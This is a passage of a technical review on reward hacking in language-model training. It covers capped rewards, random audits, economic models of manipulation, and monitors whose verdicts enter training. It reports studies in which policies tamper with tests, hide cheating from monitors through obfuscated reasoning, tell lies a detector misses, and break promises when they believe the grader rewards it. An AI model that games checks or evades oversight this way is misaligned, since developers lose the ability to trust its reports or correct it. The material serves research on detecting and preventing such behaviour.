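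### Capped and saturating rewards

Per-output caps can still help, because a very high score from a reward model is often a sign of error. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score $\hat r$ with

$$u(x,y)=\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $\hat r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The new reward rises almost in a straight line while an answer scores well below the reference, then flattens out and never exceeds 0.

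They derive the formula from the goal of weighting each answer's probability under the original policy by the chance that it is "good", meaning that an annotator would prefer it to the reference answer. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau=1$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)}$. This matches the goal if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. The Bradley–Terry model gives that probability as $\sigma(\hat r-\hat r_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

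Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw score raises the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of about 10, although few readers would notice a difference between them. Training on the transformed reward raises it by a factor of only 1.01. At $\tau=0.1$, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.1.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy on helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models with 220 million parameters. Their transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every KL divergence, according to two judges. Policies trained on the raw score increasingly produced lists and advice to consult a doctor or lawyer, and the transformation substantially reduced both. For helpfulness, they set the transformation's reference to the 85th percentile of the original policy's scores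 on each prompt. A fixed reference of 0 for all prompts did worse than no transformation, which makes sense because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt.

The transformation also helps when developers add several rewards. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. Capping each reward prevents a huge, mistaken score on one criterion from offsetting failure on the rest.

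In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) bound the reward above and below. Their *preference as reward* is $\sigma(\hat r-\hat r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the probability under the reward model that the policy's answer is better than the reference answer. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the data. A language-model judge then compared its answers with those of the starting policy, adjusting for length.

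| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as reward | 70.8% |

The clipped reward failed as badly as the raw one, perhaps because its cap depends on the policy's own recent scores and rises as the policy exploits the reward model. A reference answer from the starting policy, by contrast, does not change during training.

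The reward model's preferences matched the judge's until they reached about 0.8, and above that they became a poor guide to quality. This is direct evidence for flattening the reward at the top. But Fu and colleagues say their method did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that performance stays high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

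Fu and colleagues think the method works mainly by stabilizing the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make those predictions erratic, which makes the policy's updates erratic too. Their theorem adds little support because its bound on the variance of the total reward, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, is one million at their discount factor of 0.999. The results for GRPO, which has no critic, are better evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 when they trained on the raw score and ended at 0.62 when they used preference as reward. With Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81.

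### Why a cap is not enough

A cap limits the reward for an exploit, but the exploit still beats any honest answer that scores less. Graders that return only 0 or 1 have the tightest possible cap, yet rewarding the word "python" destroyed a policy's ability to do arithmetic. With the log-sigmoid reward at $\tau=0.1$, even an unlimited score can multiply an exploit's odds against an answer at the reference level by at most about 1,000. But if the honest attempts score 3 points below the reference, as they might on a hard prompt, the factor can reach 17 trillion.

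A cap removes the advantage of an exploit only if honest work also reaches the cap, because both then receive the same reward. Wang and colleagues' advice to choose a reference that the policy can attain therefore matters for safety as well as for learning. However, the policy then has little incentive to do better than the reference.

With GRPO, the size of an exploit's score often doesn't matter. The only cheating output in the first section's group of four scored 1 and had an advantage of +1.73. Its advantage would have been the same with a score of 100 or 0.01, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore already caps the advantage of any output, at $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ outputs.

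Flattening the reward helps the honest answers if their scores differ. Here the exploit has a raw score of 10, and preference as reward uses a reference score of 1.

| Output | Raw score | Advantage from raw score | Advantage from preference as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, poor | 0 | −0.82 | −1.31 |
| Honest, average | 1 | −0.57 | −0.46 |
| Honest, good | 2 | −0.32 | +0.39 |
| Exploit | 10 | +1.70 | +1.38 |

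With the raw score, the update discourages even the good honest answer. With the transformed score, it encourages that answer but still encourages the exploit most. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-N with a single reward model picks the same winner as before.

### Responding less to data that can be manipulated

Instead of capping the total, a designer can give less weight to the features that are easiest to fake. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. Each site has a true relevance $\eta$, and its owner has some ability $\gamma$ to game the ranking. The search engine sees only

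$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma,$$

where $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate and $\beta$ is how strongly the ranking responds to them. The ranking score is $\beta x+\beta_0$, and the search engine wants it to be as close as possible to $\eta$.

Suppose that $m=1$, and that $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. The best constant $\beta_0$ is then 0, and the average squared error is

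$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real relevance, and the second is the error from manipulation.

| How the search engine chooses $\beta$ | $\beta$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody manipulates | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the data and the rule agree | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best value in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

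If a search engine starts at $\beta=1$, the regression slope is only 0.5, so the data predict relevance less well than $\beta=1$ implies. When it lowers $\beta$ to 0.5, owners manipulate less and the slope rises to 0.8. Repeating this leads to $\beta=0.68$, where the rule is the best possible one for the data it produces. A slightly lower $\beta$ is still better, because it barely worsens the rule's fit to the data but reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative. At $\beta=0.59$ the slope is 0.74, so refitting would raise $\beta$ again, and the search engine has to commit to not raising it.

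Developers who keep retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs are doing something like the repeated re-estimation. The result suggests that they should give features such as length or a confident tone less weight than the best fit to the preference data on those outputs would give them. The correction is moderate. If relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best $\beta$ is never below 79% of the re-estimated value, however easy manipulation becomes. Scaling down the whole score would have no effect in GRPO, so developers have to reduce the weight on some features and not others. Frankel and Kartik give the example of credit scores, which should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on current use of credit if the history is harder to manipulate.

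The model assumes that rules are linear, that owners manipulate their data in proportion to the reward, and that some owners are better at gaming than others. If all owners inflated their data equally, the search engine could subtract the inflation. The model also treats manipulation as pure waste and accuracy as the only goal, whereas training also aims to improve the policy. If a feature such as citing sources partly improves an answer and partly just makes it look better, putting less weight on that feature also weakens the incentive to improve. Frankel and Kartik note that their result can reverse when the designer wants to encourage higher values of $x$.

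### Contracts for unknown options

Nobody can list everything a policy might learn to do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer in a similar position, who knows only some of a worker's options and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

Suppose the employer pays the worker a third of the value of the output. The worker has one known option, which produces 1,800 on average and costs 200 in effort, so it is worth $600-200=400$ to the worker. Any option the worker prefers, known or unknown, must be worth at least 400, so it must pay at least 400. The employer keeps twice what the worker is paid and therefore gets at least 800. In symbols, if the worker's share is $\alpha$ and the known option is worth $V$ to the worker, the employer gets at least

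$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V.$$

Carroll proves that no other contract without randomness has a better guarantee than the best contract of this kind. For a known option with expected output $Y$ and cost $k$, the best share is $\sqrt{k/Y}$, which is exactly a third here.

A contract with a threshold can do much worse. Suppose the employer pays 600 for any output of at least 1,000. If the worker can produce exactly 1,000 without effort, by a method the employer doesn't know about, the worker earns 600 for using it and the employer keeps only 400. A test suite that gives full reward for barely passing creates the same problem.

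The guarantee holds only if payment depends on the real output. If the worker can inflate the measured output by an average of $e$, the employer's guarantee falls by $e$, so in the example an average inflation of 800 would remove it entirely. Such inflation is the central difficulty for a reward model. Carroll's best contract has no cap, but a cap can be useful when output can be inflated, because it stops payment from rising in the range where the measurement is least reliable.

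Carroll also assumes that payments cannot be negative and that bad actions bring the worker no large private benefit, such as from stealing the output. The worker also has to find an option at least as good as the known one, which training may fail to do. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that an employer can usually improve the guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts. Randomness is useful for evaluators too, because developers can check a few randomly chosen outputs against the truth, and the policy cannot predict which ones.

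### When an audit deters an exploit

Suppose an exploit earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6 on average. A more reliable auditor, such as a person or an expensive model, checks some outputs at random. Let $c$ be the probability that it catches a given exploit, and suppose that a caught exploit loses its reward and pays a penalty $P$. The exploit then earns $(1-c)-cP$ on average, which is less than 0.6 exactly when

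$$c\,(1+P)>0.4.$$

Without a penalty, the auditor has to catch more than 40% of exploits, but with a penalty of 9, it only has to catch just over 4%. The requirement is stricter on hard tasks. $c(1+P)$ has to exceed 0.8 if honest work earns only 0.2, and 1 if the policy can't do the task at all.

The catch probability is the share of outputs audited multiplied by the share of exploits the auditor recognizes. An exploit that the auditor never recognizes has a catch probability of zero, so no penalty deters it. Penalizing honest outputs by mistake also weakens deterrence. Suppose the auditor checks 10% of outputs, recognizes half of the exploits and applies a penalty of 9. The exploit's average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. If the auditor also penalizes 5% of the honest outputs it checks, honest work averages 0.55, still more than the exploit. At 15%, honest work averages 0.46, which is less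 than the exploit.

Developers don't have to pick the penalty by hand. If they audit each output with probability $a$, they can give an audited output the reward

$$\hat r+\frac{r-\hat r}{a},$$

where $r$ is the auditor's verdict, and leave other outputs at $\hat r$. The average reward is then exactly $r$. With $a=0.1$, an exploit that scores 1 and is really worth 0 gets $1-10=-9$ when audited. Good work that the evaluator wrongly rejects gets +10, so the same audit corrects false rejects. The drawback is noise. The exploit's reward has a standard deviation of 3 at $a=0.1$ and about 10 at $a=0.01$.

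### Trusted grading on some steps

Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty grader with an accurate one during training, which is close to an audit without a penalty. Using the accurate grader on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the accurate grader on every second step.

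The audit condition predicts part of these results. With no penalty, the exploit gets less reward than honest answers once the share of trusted steps exceeds $1-h$, where $h$ is the policy's honest accuracy. The policies started at about 20% accuracy, so the share would have to exceed 80% at first. Trusting one step in ten falls far short of that, which fits the collapse. Trusting one step in two should also have been too little at the start, yet it worked.

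It worked without stopping the policy from using the trigger. In most cases the policy came to use the trigger in nearly every output, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then gave every output in a group the same reward, so the policy learned only from the accurate grader. This also explains why accurate grading on one step in ten produced a delay, since 50 of the 500 steps still rewarded correct arithmetic. The trigger here was an unnecessary word, which is harmless, but the result would be much less reassuring if the trigger were something like deleting a failing test.

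The half-reliable "python" trigger is closer to an exploit that an audit of individual outputs catches half the time. It earned more reward than honest work at first, yet the policies never learned to exploit it. An audit can therefore succeed even when the condition fails for a while, as long as the exploit is rare at first and the policy is learning the task quickly.

How often developers can use a more expensive grader depends on their budget. At the prices in Plesner and colleagues' medical experiments, replacing the cheap grader with Claude Opus 4.6 on every tenth step would cost about \$14 per 1,000 tasks, and replacing it on every second step would cost about \$67.

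### Whether training responds to rare, large penalties

Under the audit condition, a 1% chance of losing 40 is equivalent to a 40% chance of losing 1. This holds for an algorithm whose average update is proportional to reward, but not for GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of six contains one exploit and five honest attempts, three of which succeed. The table shows how often the auditor has to catch the exploit before its average advantage turns negative.

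| Penalty | Required by the audit condition | Required under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 9 | 4% | 24% |
| 39 | 1% | 24% |

Raising the penalty above 9 brings almost no further benefit, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In a group of 16 with the same honest success rate, the required rate still can't fall below about 17%. Large penalties also make right answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones. In the group of six, a successful honest attempt normally has an advantage 2.1 higher than a failed one, but the difference shrinks to 0.07 if the auditor catches the exploit and applies a penalty of 39.

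Dr. GRPO, a variant described in Gupta and Joshi's review, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the audit condition holds on average. Other parts of training can still weaken a large penalty. However large the penalty, PPO stops lowering an output's probability within an update once it has fallen by a set fraction (20% in Fu and colleagues' settings). Many training runs, including theirs, also limit the overall size of each update.

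Rare audits also take longer to discourage an exploit. A policy trained only on its rewards learns nothing about a penalty until it receives one, unlike a person, who can read that tax evasion carries a heavy fine. Egashira and colleagues' runs produced 256 outputs per step. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit and the auditor catches 1% of those, it catches one about every 39 steps, while training rewards about 99 others. The exploit may be common by the time the penalties have much effect. At a catch rate of 10%, the first penalty would arrive after about four steps.

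Frequent audits with moderate penalties are safer than rare audits with severe ones. Developers can catch more exploits without running more audits by checking high-scoring outputs more often, since successful exploits receive high scores. The corrected reward remains accurate on average if each output's correction uses that output's own audit probability and that probability is never zero.

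## Monitors whose verdicts enter the training signal

An audit checks a few outputs with a reliable judge, whereas a monitor usually checks every output with a less reliable one. If developers subtract a penalty $P$ from the reward whenever the monitor flags an output, a missed detection acts like a false accept, and a false alarm acts like a false reject, penalizing legitimate work.

### Why the lowest detection rate matters

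Suppose a cheat earns $g$ before any penalty and honest work earns $h$. The monitor flags the cheat with probability $d$ and honest work with probability $f$. The cheat pays better when $g-dP>h-fP$, or

$$g-h\;>\;(d-f)\,P.$$

This resembles the audit condition, except that a flagged output keeps its original reward and the condition also includes false alarms. With $g=1$, $h=0.6$, $P=2$ and no false alarms, the monitor must catch more than 20% of cheats.

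But a policy can usually cheat in several ways, and the monitor may catch some far more often than others. The table compares two monitors under the same penalty. Honest work earns 0.60.

| Way of cheating | Share of cheating before training | Uneven monitor: detection rate | Cheat's average reward | Even monitor: detection rate | Cheat's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | −0.98 | 60% | −0.20 |
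| B | 9% | 95% | −0.90 | 60% | −0.20 |
| C | 1% | 0% | +1.00 | 60% | −0.20 |
| All | 100% | 98% | | 60% | |

The uneven monitor catches 98% of cheats in a test before training, but cheating by method C still gets more reward than honest work. Training makes C common, so the detection rate falls towards zero and the flags disappear while the cheating continues. The even monitor misses 40% of cheats, but under it no method of cheating gets more reward than honest work.

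No penalty can deter a cheat that the monitor flags no more often than it flags honest work. Larger penalties also take more reward from honest work that the monitor flags by mistake. If the monitor flags 5% of honest work, a penalty of 9 lowers the average reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.15. On a hard task where honest work earns only 0.2, the average falls to −0.25, so a policy does better by declining the task if declining earns 0.

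The lowest rate matters only among behaviours the policy can reach, but a large training run reaches rare ones too. If the policy cheats in 5% of its outputs and 1% of those cheats are of type C, a run with 1,024 outputs per step produces a type C cheat about once every two steps.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this switch in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy also returns the test that checks its answer, so it can cheat by tampering with the test. Their monitor caught every case where the policy replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other cheat. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of its outputs, and the monitor would have caught a little under half of those. Training with a penalty eliminated the detectable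 cheat, but the policy then cheated undetected in about 26% of its outputs. The size of the penalty made little difference. Among the standard methods they compared, a developer who could see only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags would have picked this policy as the best.

### Penalizing flagged reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a monitor can search it for plans to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized reasoning that such a monitor flagged. Cundy and Gleave (2025) recount in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the policy's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, resulting in "obfuscated reward hacking".

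The reward for cheating depends on the final answer, while the penalty depends only on the reasoning. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty by changing its reasoning and still keep the reward, which it would lose if it stopped cheating. Developers also lose evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because they can no longer assume that a plan to misbehave would show up in the reasoning.

### When lie detectors produce honesty

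Cundy and Gleave tested when training with a lie detector produces honesty and when it produces evasion. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

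Their detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on the 5% of examples that had reliable labels, then used it to help simulated labellers compare the remaining pairs. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%). They then trained policies on these comparisons, either with GRPO and a reward model or directly with DPO.

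| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Share of the policy's answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

From the average detection rate alone, we would expect honesty in all three cases. A lie caught with probability $d$ earns $2-3d$ on average, which is less than the truth earns once $d$ exceeds a third. At 57%, a typical lie from the dataset would earn only 0.29. The GRPO policy lied anyway because it had learned to tell lies that the detector rarely catches. Its lying rate jumped above 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%.

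Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that determine the outcome:

- **Detector accuracy.** Allowing false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the detection rate from about 68% to 91%. In this design, a false alarm only sends an honest answer to a more careful reviewer, so it costs money but no reward. A developer who sets a stricter threshold to save on reviews could therefore end up with a deceptive policy.
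- **The KL penalty.** At a detection rate of about 68%, policies trained with a KL weight below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. Lying fell towards zero as the weight increased, because the reference policy was honest. At 91% detection, the weight mattered much less.
- **Exploration.** With GRPO, the policy can try out lies and find which ones escape detection. DPO's fixed pairs make this harder, and its policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

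The good result at high accuracy may depend partly on the reward model learning poorly. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the labels contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to reward them. A stronger reward model, trained on the exact reward values, generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, although the results showed no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

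The experiment used one dataset and simulated labellers. The detector read the original model's activations, not the trained policy's, so the results don't show whether a policy could learn to change its activations to avoid detection. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty, a training method with little exploration, and another monitor that developers keep out of training.

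### Keeping a monitor for measurement only

A policy can't gain from a monitor's missed detections if the monitor never affects its reward. Developers can instead run the monitor on finished models and discard any model that fails. Matt MacDermott argues for this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). In his example, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned models fail it 90% of the time, but a misaligned model needs only small changes to pass.

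If developers train against this test, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays near 10%. If they use the test only to reject finished models, 18% of models pass (9% aligned and 9% misaligned), so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, developers need 5.6 attempts to get a model that passes.

Rejection is safer here because it can apply only limited optimization. Discarding 82% of models can make any given kind of model at most 5.6 times as likely, by the same reasoning that bounds a quantilizer. Training has no such limit because it can search directly for a model that passes. But if developers repeatedly adjust their methods in response to the test results, they gradually turn the test into a training signal.

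The benefit also depends on how common aligned models are to begin with. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The example also assumes that each method succeeds or fails independently. If they all fail for the same reason, trying more of them doesn't help.

### Confining what the policy learns from flagged outputs

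Retraining from scratch is expensive, and a monitor kept for measurement can't help the policy learn. Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT (October 2026), uses the monitor during training without changing the reward. It adapts *gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced as a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. GRAFT works as follows:

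1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters to every layer, a "retain" set and a "forget" set.
2. Sample outputs with both sets switched on, and reward them as usual, whether or not the monitor flags them.
3. Update both sets on unflagged outputs. On flagged outputs, update only the forget set, with twice the usual strength.
4. Meanwhile, train the model with only the retain set switched on, using *anchor* tasks that don't allow the known cheats.
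5. After training, remove the forget set.

Doubling the update in step 3 keeps the overall push towards flagged behaviour about the same as in ordinary training, so a cheat that the monitor misses has no advantage over one it catches. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheats less strongly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

On the number puzzles, the policy cheated in up to 38% of its outputs while both sets were on, almost always in the detectable way. With the forget set removed, it cheated in 1.6%, below the original 4.7%. Its success rate on a version of the task where cheating was impossible rose from 60% to 79% according to the paper's table, although the text gives a gain of about 16 points. When Ward and colleagues trained both sets on every output and then removed one, the policy still cheated in about 22% of its outputs, so the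 low cheating rate depended on the routing.

Undetected cheats also update the retain set, so GRAFT works only if those updates stay small or rare. On the puzzles, the policy already earned full reward through the detectable cheat and had little to gain from finding another. This can't explain every result. In some smaller experiments, the policy kept producing undetected cheats throughout training, yet removing the forget set still suppressed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may learn a general tendency to cheat, but their evidence is limited.

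They also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. GRAFT led to less cheating than a penalty on all six, but often to worse task performance. The anchor steps used the same tasks with a penalty for flagged outputs, so the monitor had some influence on the reward. When they swapped which cheats the monitor could detect, GRAFT failed on one task, and the final model cheated about 60% of the time. A penalty worked slightly better on a variant of a sorting task where the policy cheated on every prompt. GRAFT kept rewarding the cheat, so the policy produced no correct answers to learn from.

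A third experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding work, half of which contained cheating. The simulated monitor labelled only a fifth of the cheats. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT did so on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

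The evidence is promising but narrow. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, single-response tasks, and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in ordinary training. Letting an agent keep cheating during training could also cause damage unless developers isolate the training environment.

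### When good behaviour depends on the grader

Even a monitor that developers keep out of training may give misleading evidence if the policy behaves well only because it expects someone to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a way to measure this. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model looks the same as one that follows its developers' intentions.

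To test whether a model puts its grader ahead of its users, researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model puts the grader ahead of users. Changing only the belief about the grader would give an ambiguous result, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

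They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's older o3 model. The run trained capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it is less likely that the shift occurred simply because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

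They then tested honesty with a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish its work without it. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
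|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When both checkpoints believe that an evaluation rewards honesty, the late one looks more trustworthy because it breaks its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one. When both believe the opposite, the late one breaks its promise more than twice as often as the early one. A model can therefore score better on an evaluation while being less reliably honest. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task that tempts the model to falsify reports.

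This matters for monitors because the same flags often serve as both a training signal and evidence that the policy behaves well. Training against a monitor teaches the policy what the monitor penalizes, so if the flags stop, the policy may have become honest, or it may have learned what to avoid when it expects monitoring. OpenAI gives the example of a model that concludes its actions are less likely to be logged because the data are sensitive. The model might then misbehave if its good behaviour depended on monitoring.

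The study covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning could have changed more than the intended beliefs. But the method passed an independent check on a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. For one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version.

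### Whether to train against a monitor

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* turns the choice into a calculation. It considers models that *scheme*, meaning that they hide misaligned aims, and divides possible training outcomes into aligned models, schemers that the monitor can detect and schemers that it can't. Let $A$ and $W$ be the probabilities of an aligned model and a detectable schemer without training against the monitor. Let $R$ be the factor by which training against it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. If this training removes every detectable schemer, it avoids raising the probability of an undetectable one only if

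$$R\;\ge\;1+\frac{W}{A}.$$

The essay's example has $A=0.3$ and $W=0.6$, which leaves 0.1 for undetectable schemers.

| Outcome | No training against the monitor | Training with $R=1$ | Training with $R=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| Detectable schemer | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Undetectable schemer | 10% | 25% | 10% |

With $R=1$, training makes both an aligned model and an undetectable schemer 2.5 times as likely. The more often the monitor finds scheming across separate training runs, the more training has to favour alignment. The essay argues against training in this example, on the grounds that there is little evidence that $R$ reaches 3.

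The case for training against a monitor is strongest for frequent, minor faults. According to one reply to the essay, developers gain little from seeing the same failures repeatedly, and removing them makes a model more useful for safety research. Without a monitor in training, the policy still optimizes a reward that measures good behaviour imperfectly. Cundy and Gleave's results show that adding a monitor can work when it is accurate and other conditions are met. If even a detectable schemer would be disastrous, raising the chance of alignment from 30% to 75% could justify the greater risk of an undetectable one.

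The argument against training on a monitor's verdicts is that it may ruin the monitor as a measuring instrument without fixing the policy. Another reply to the essay argues that developers need several monitors with unrelated errors to estimate $R$, and don't yet have them. It adds that companies have an incentive to declare success once the flags disappear, and that outsiders will find it harder to prove them wrong.

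Developers can train against some monitors and keep others out of training. Penalties make most sense for well-understood faults that the monitor catches at a high rate in every variation an attacker can find. For deception and scheming, where a missed case matters most and reliable labels are scarce, keeping the monitor out of training seems the better default. Developers who train against a monitor also need at least one independent monitor to check it. If the training monitor's flags fall from 10% of outputs to 0.5% while the independent monitor's fall only from 10% to 8%, the policy has probably learned to evade the training monitor. If both fall to 0.5%, that is good evidence of improvement only to the extent that the two monitors don't share blind spots.
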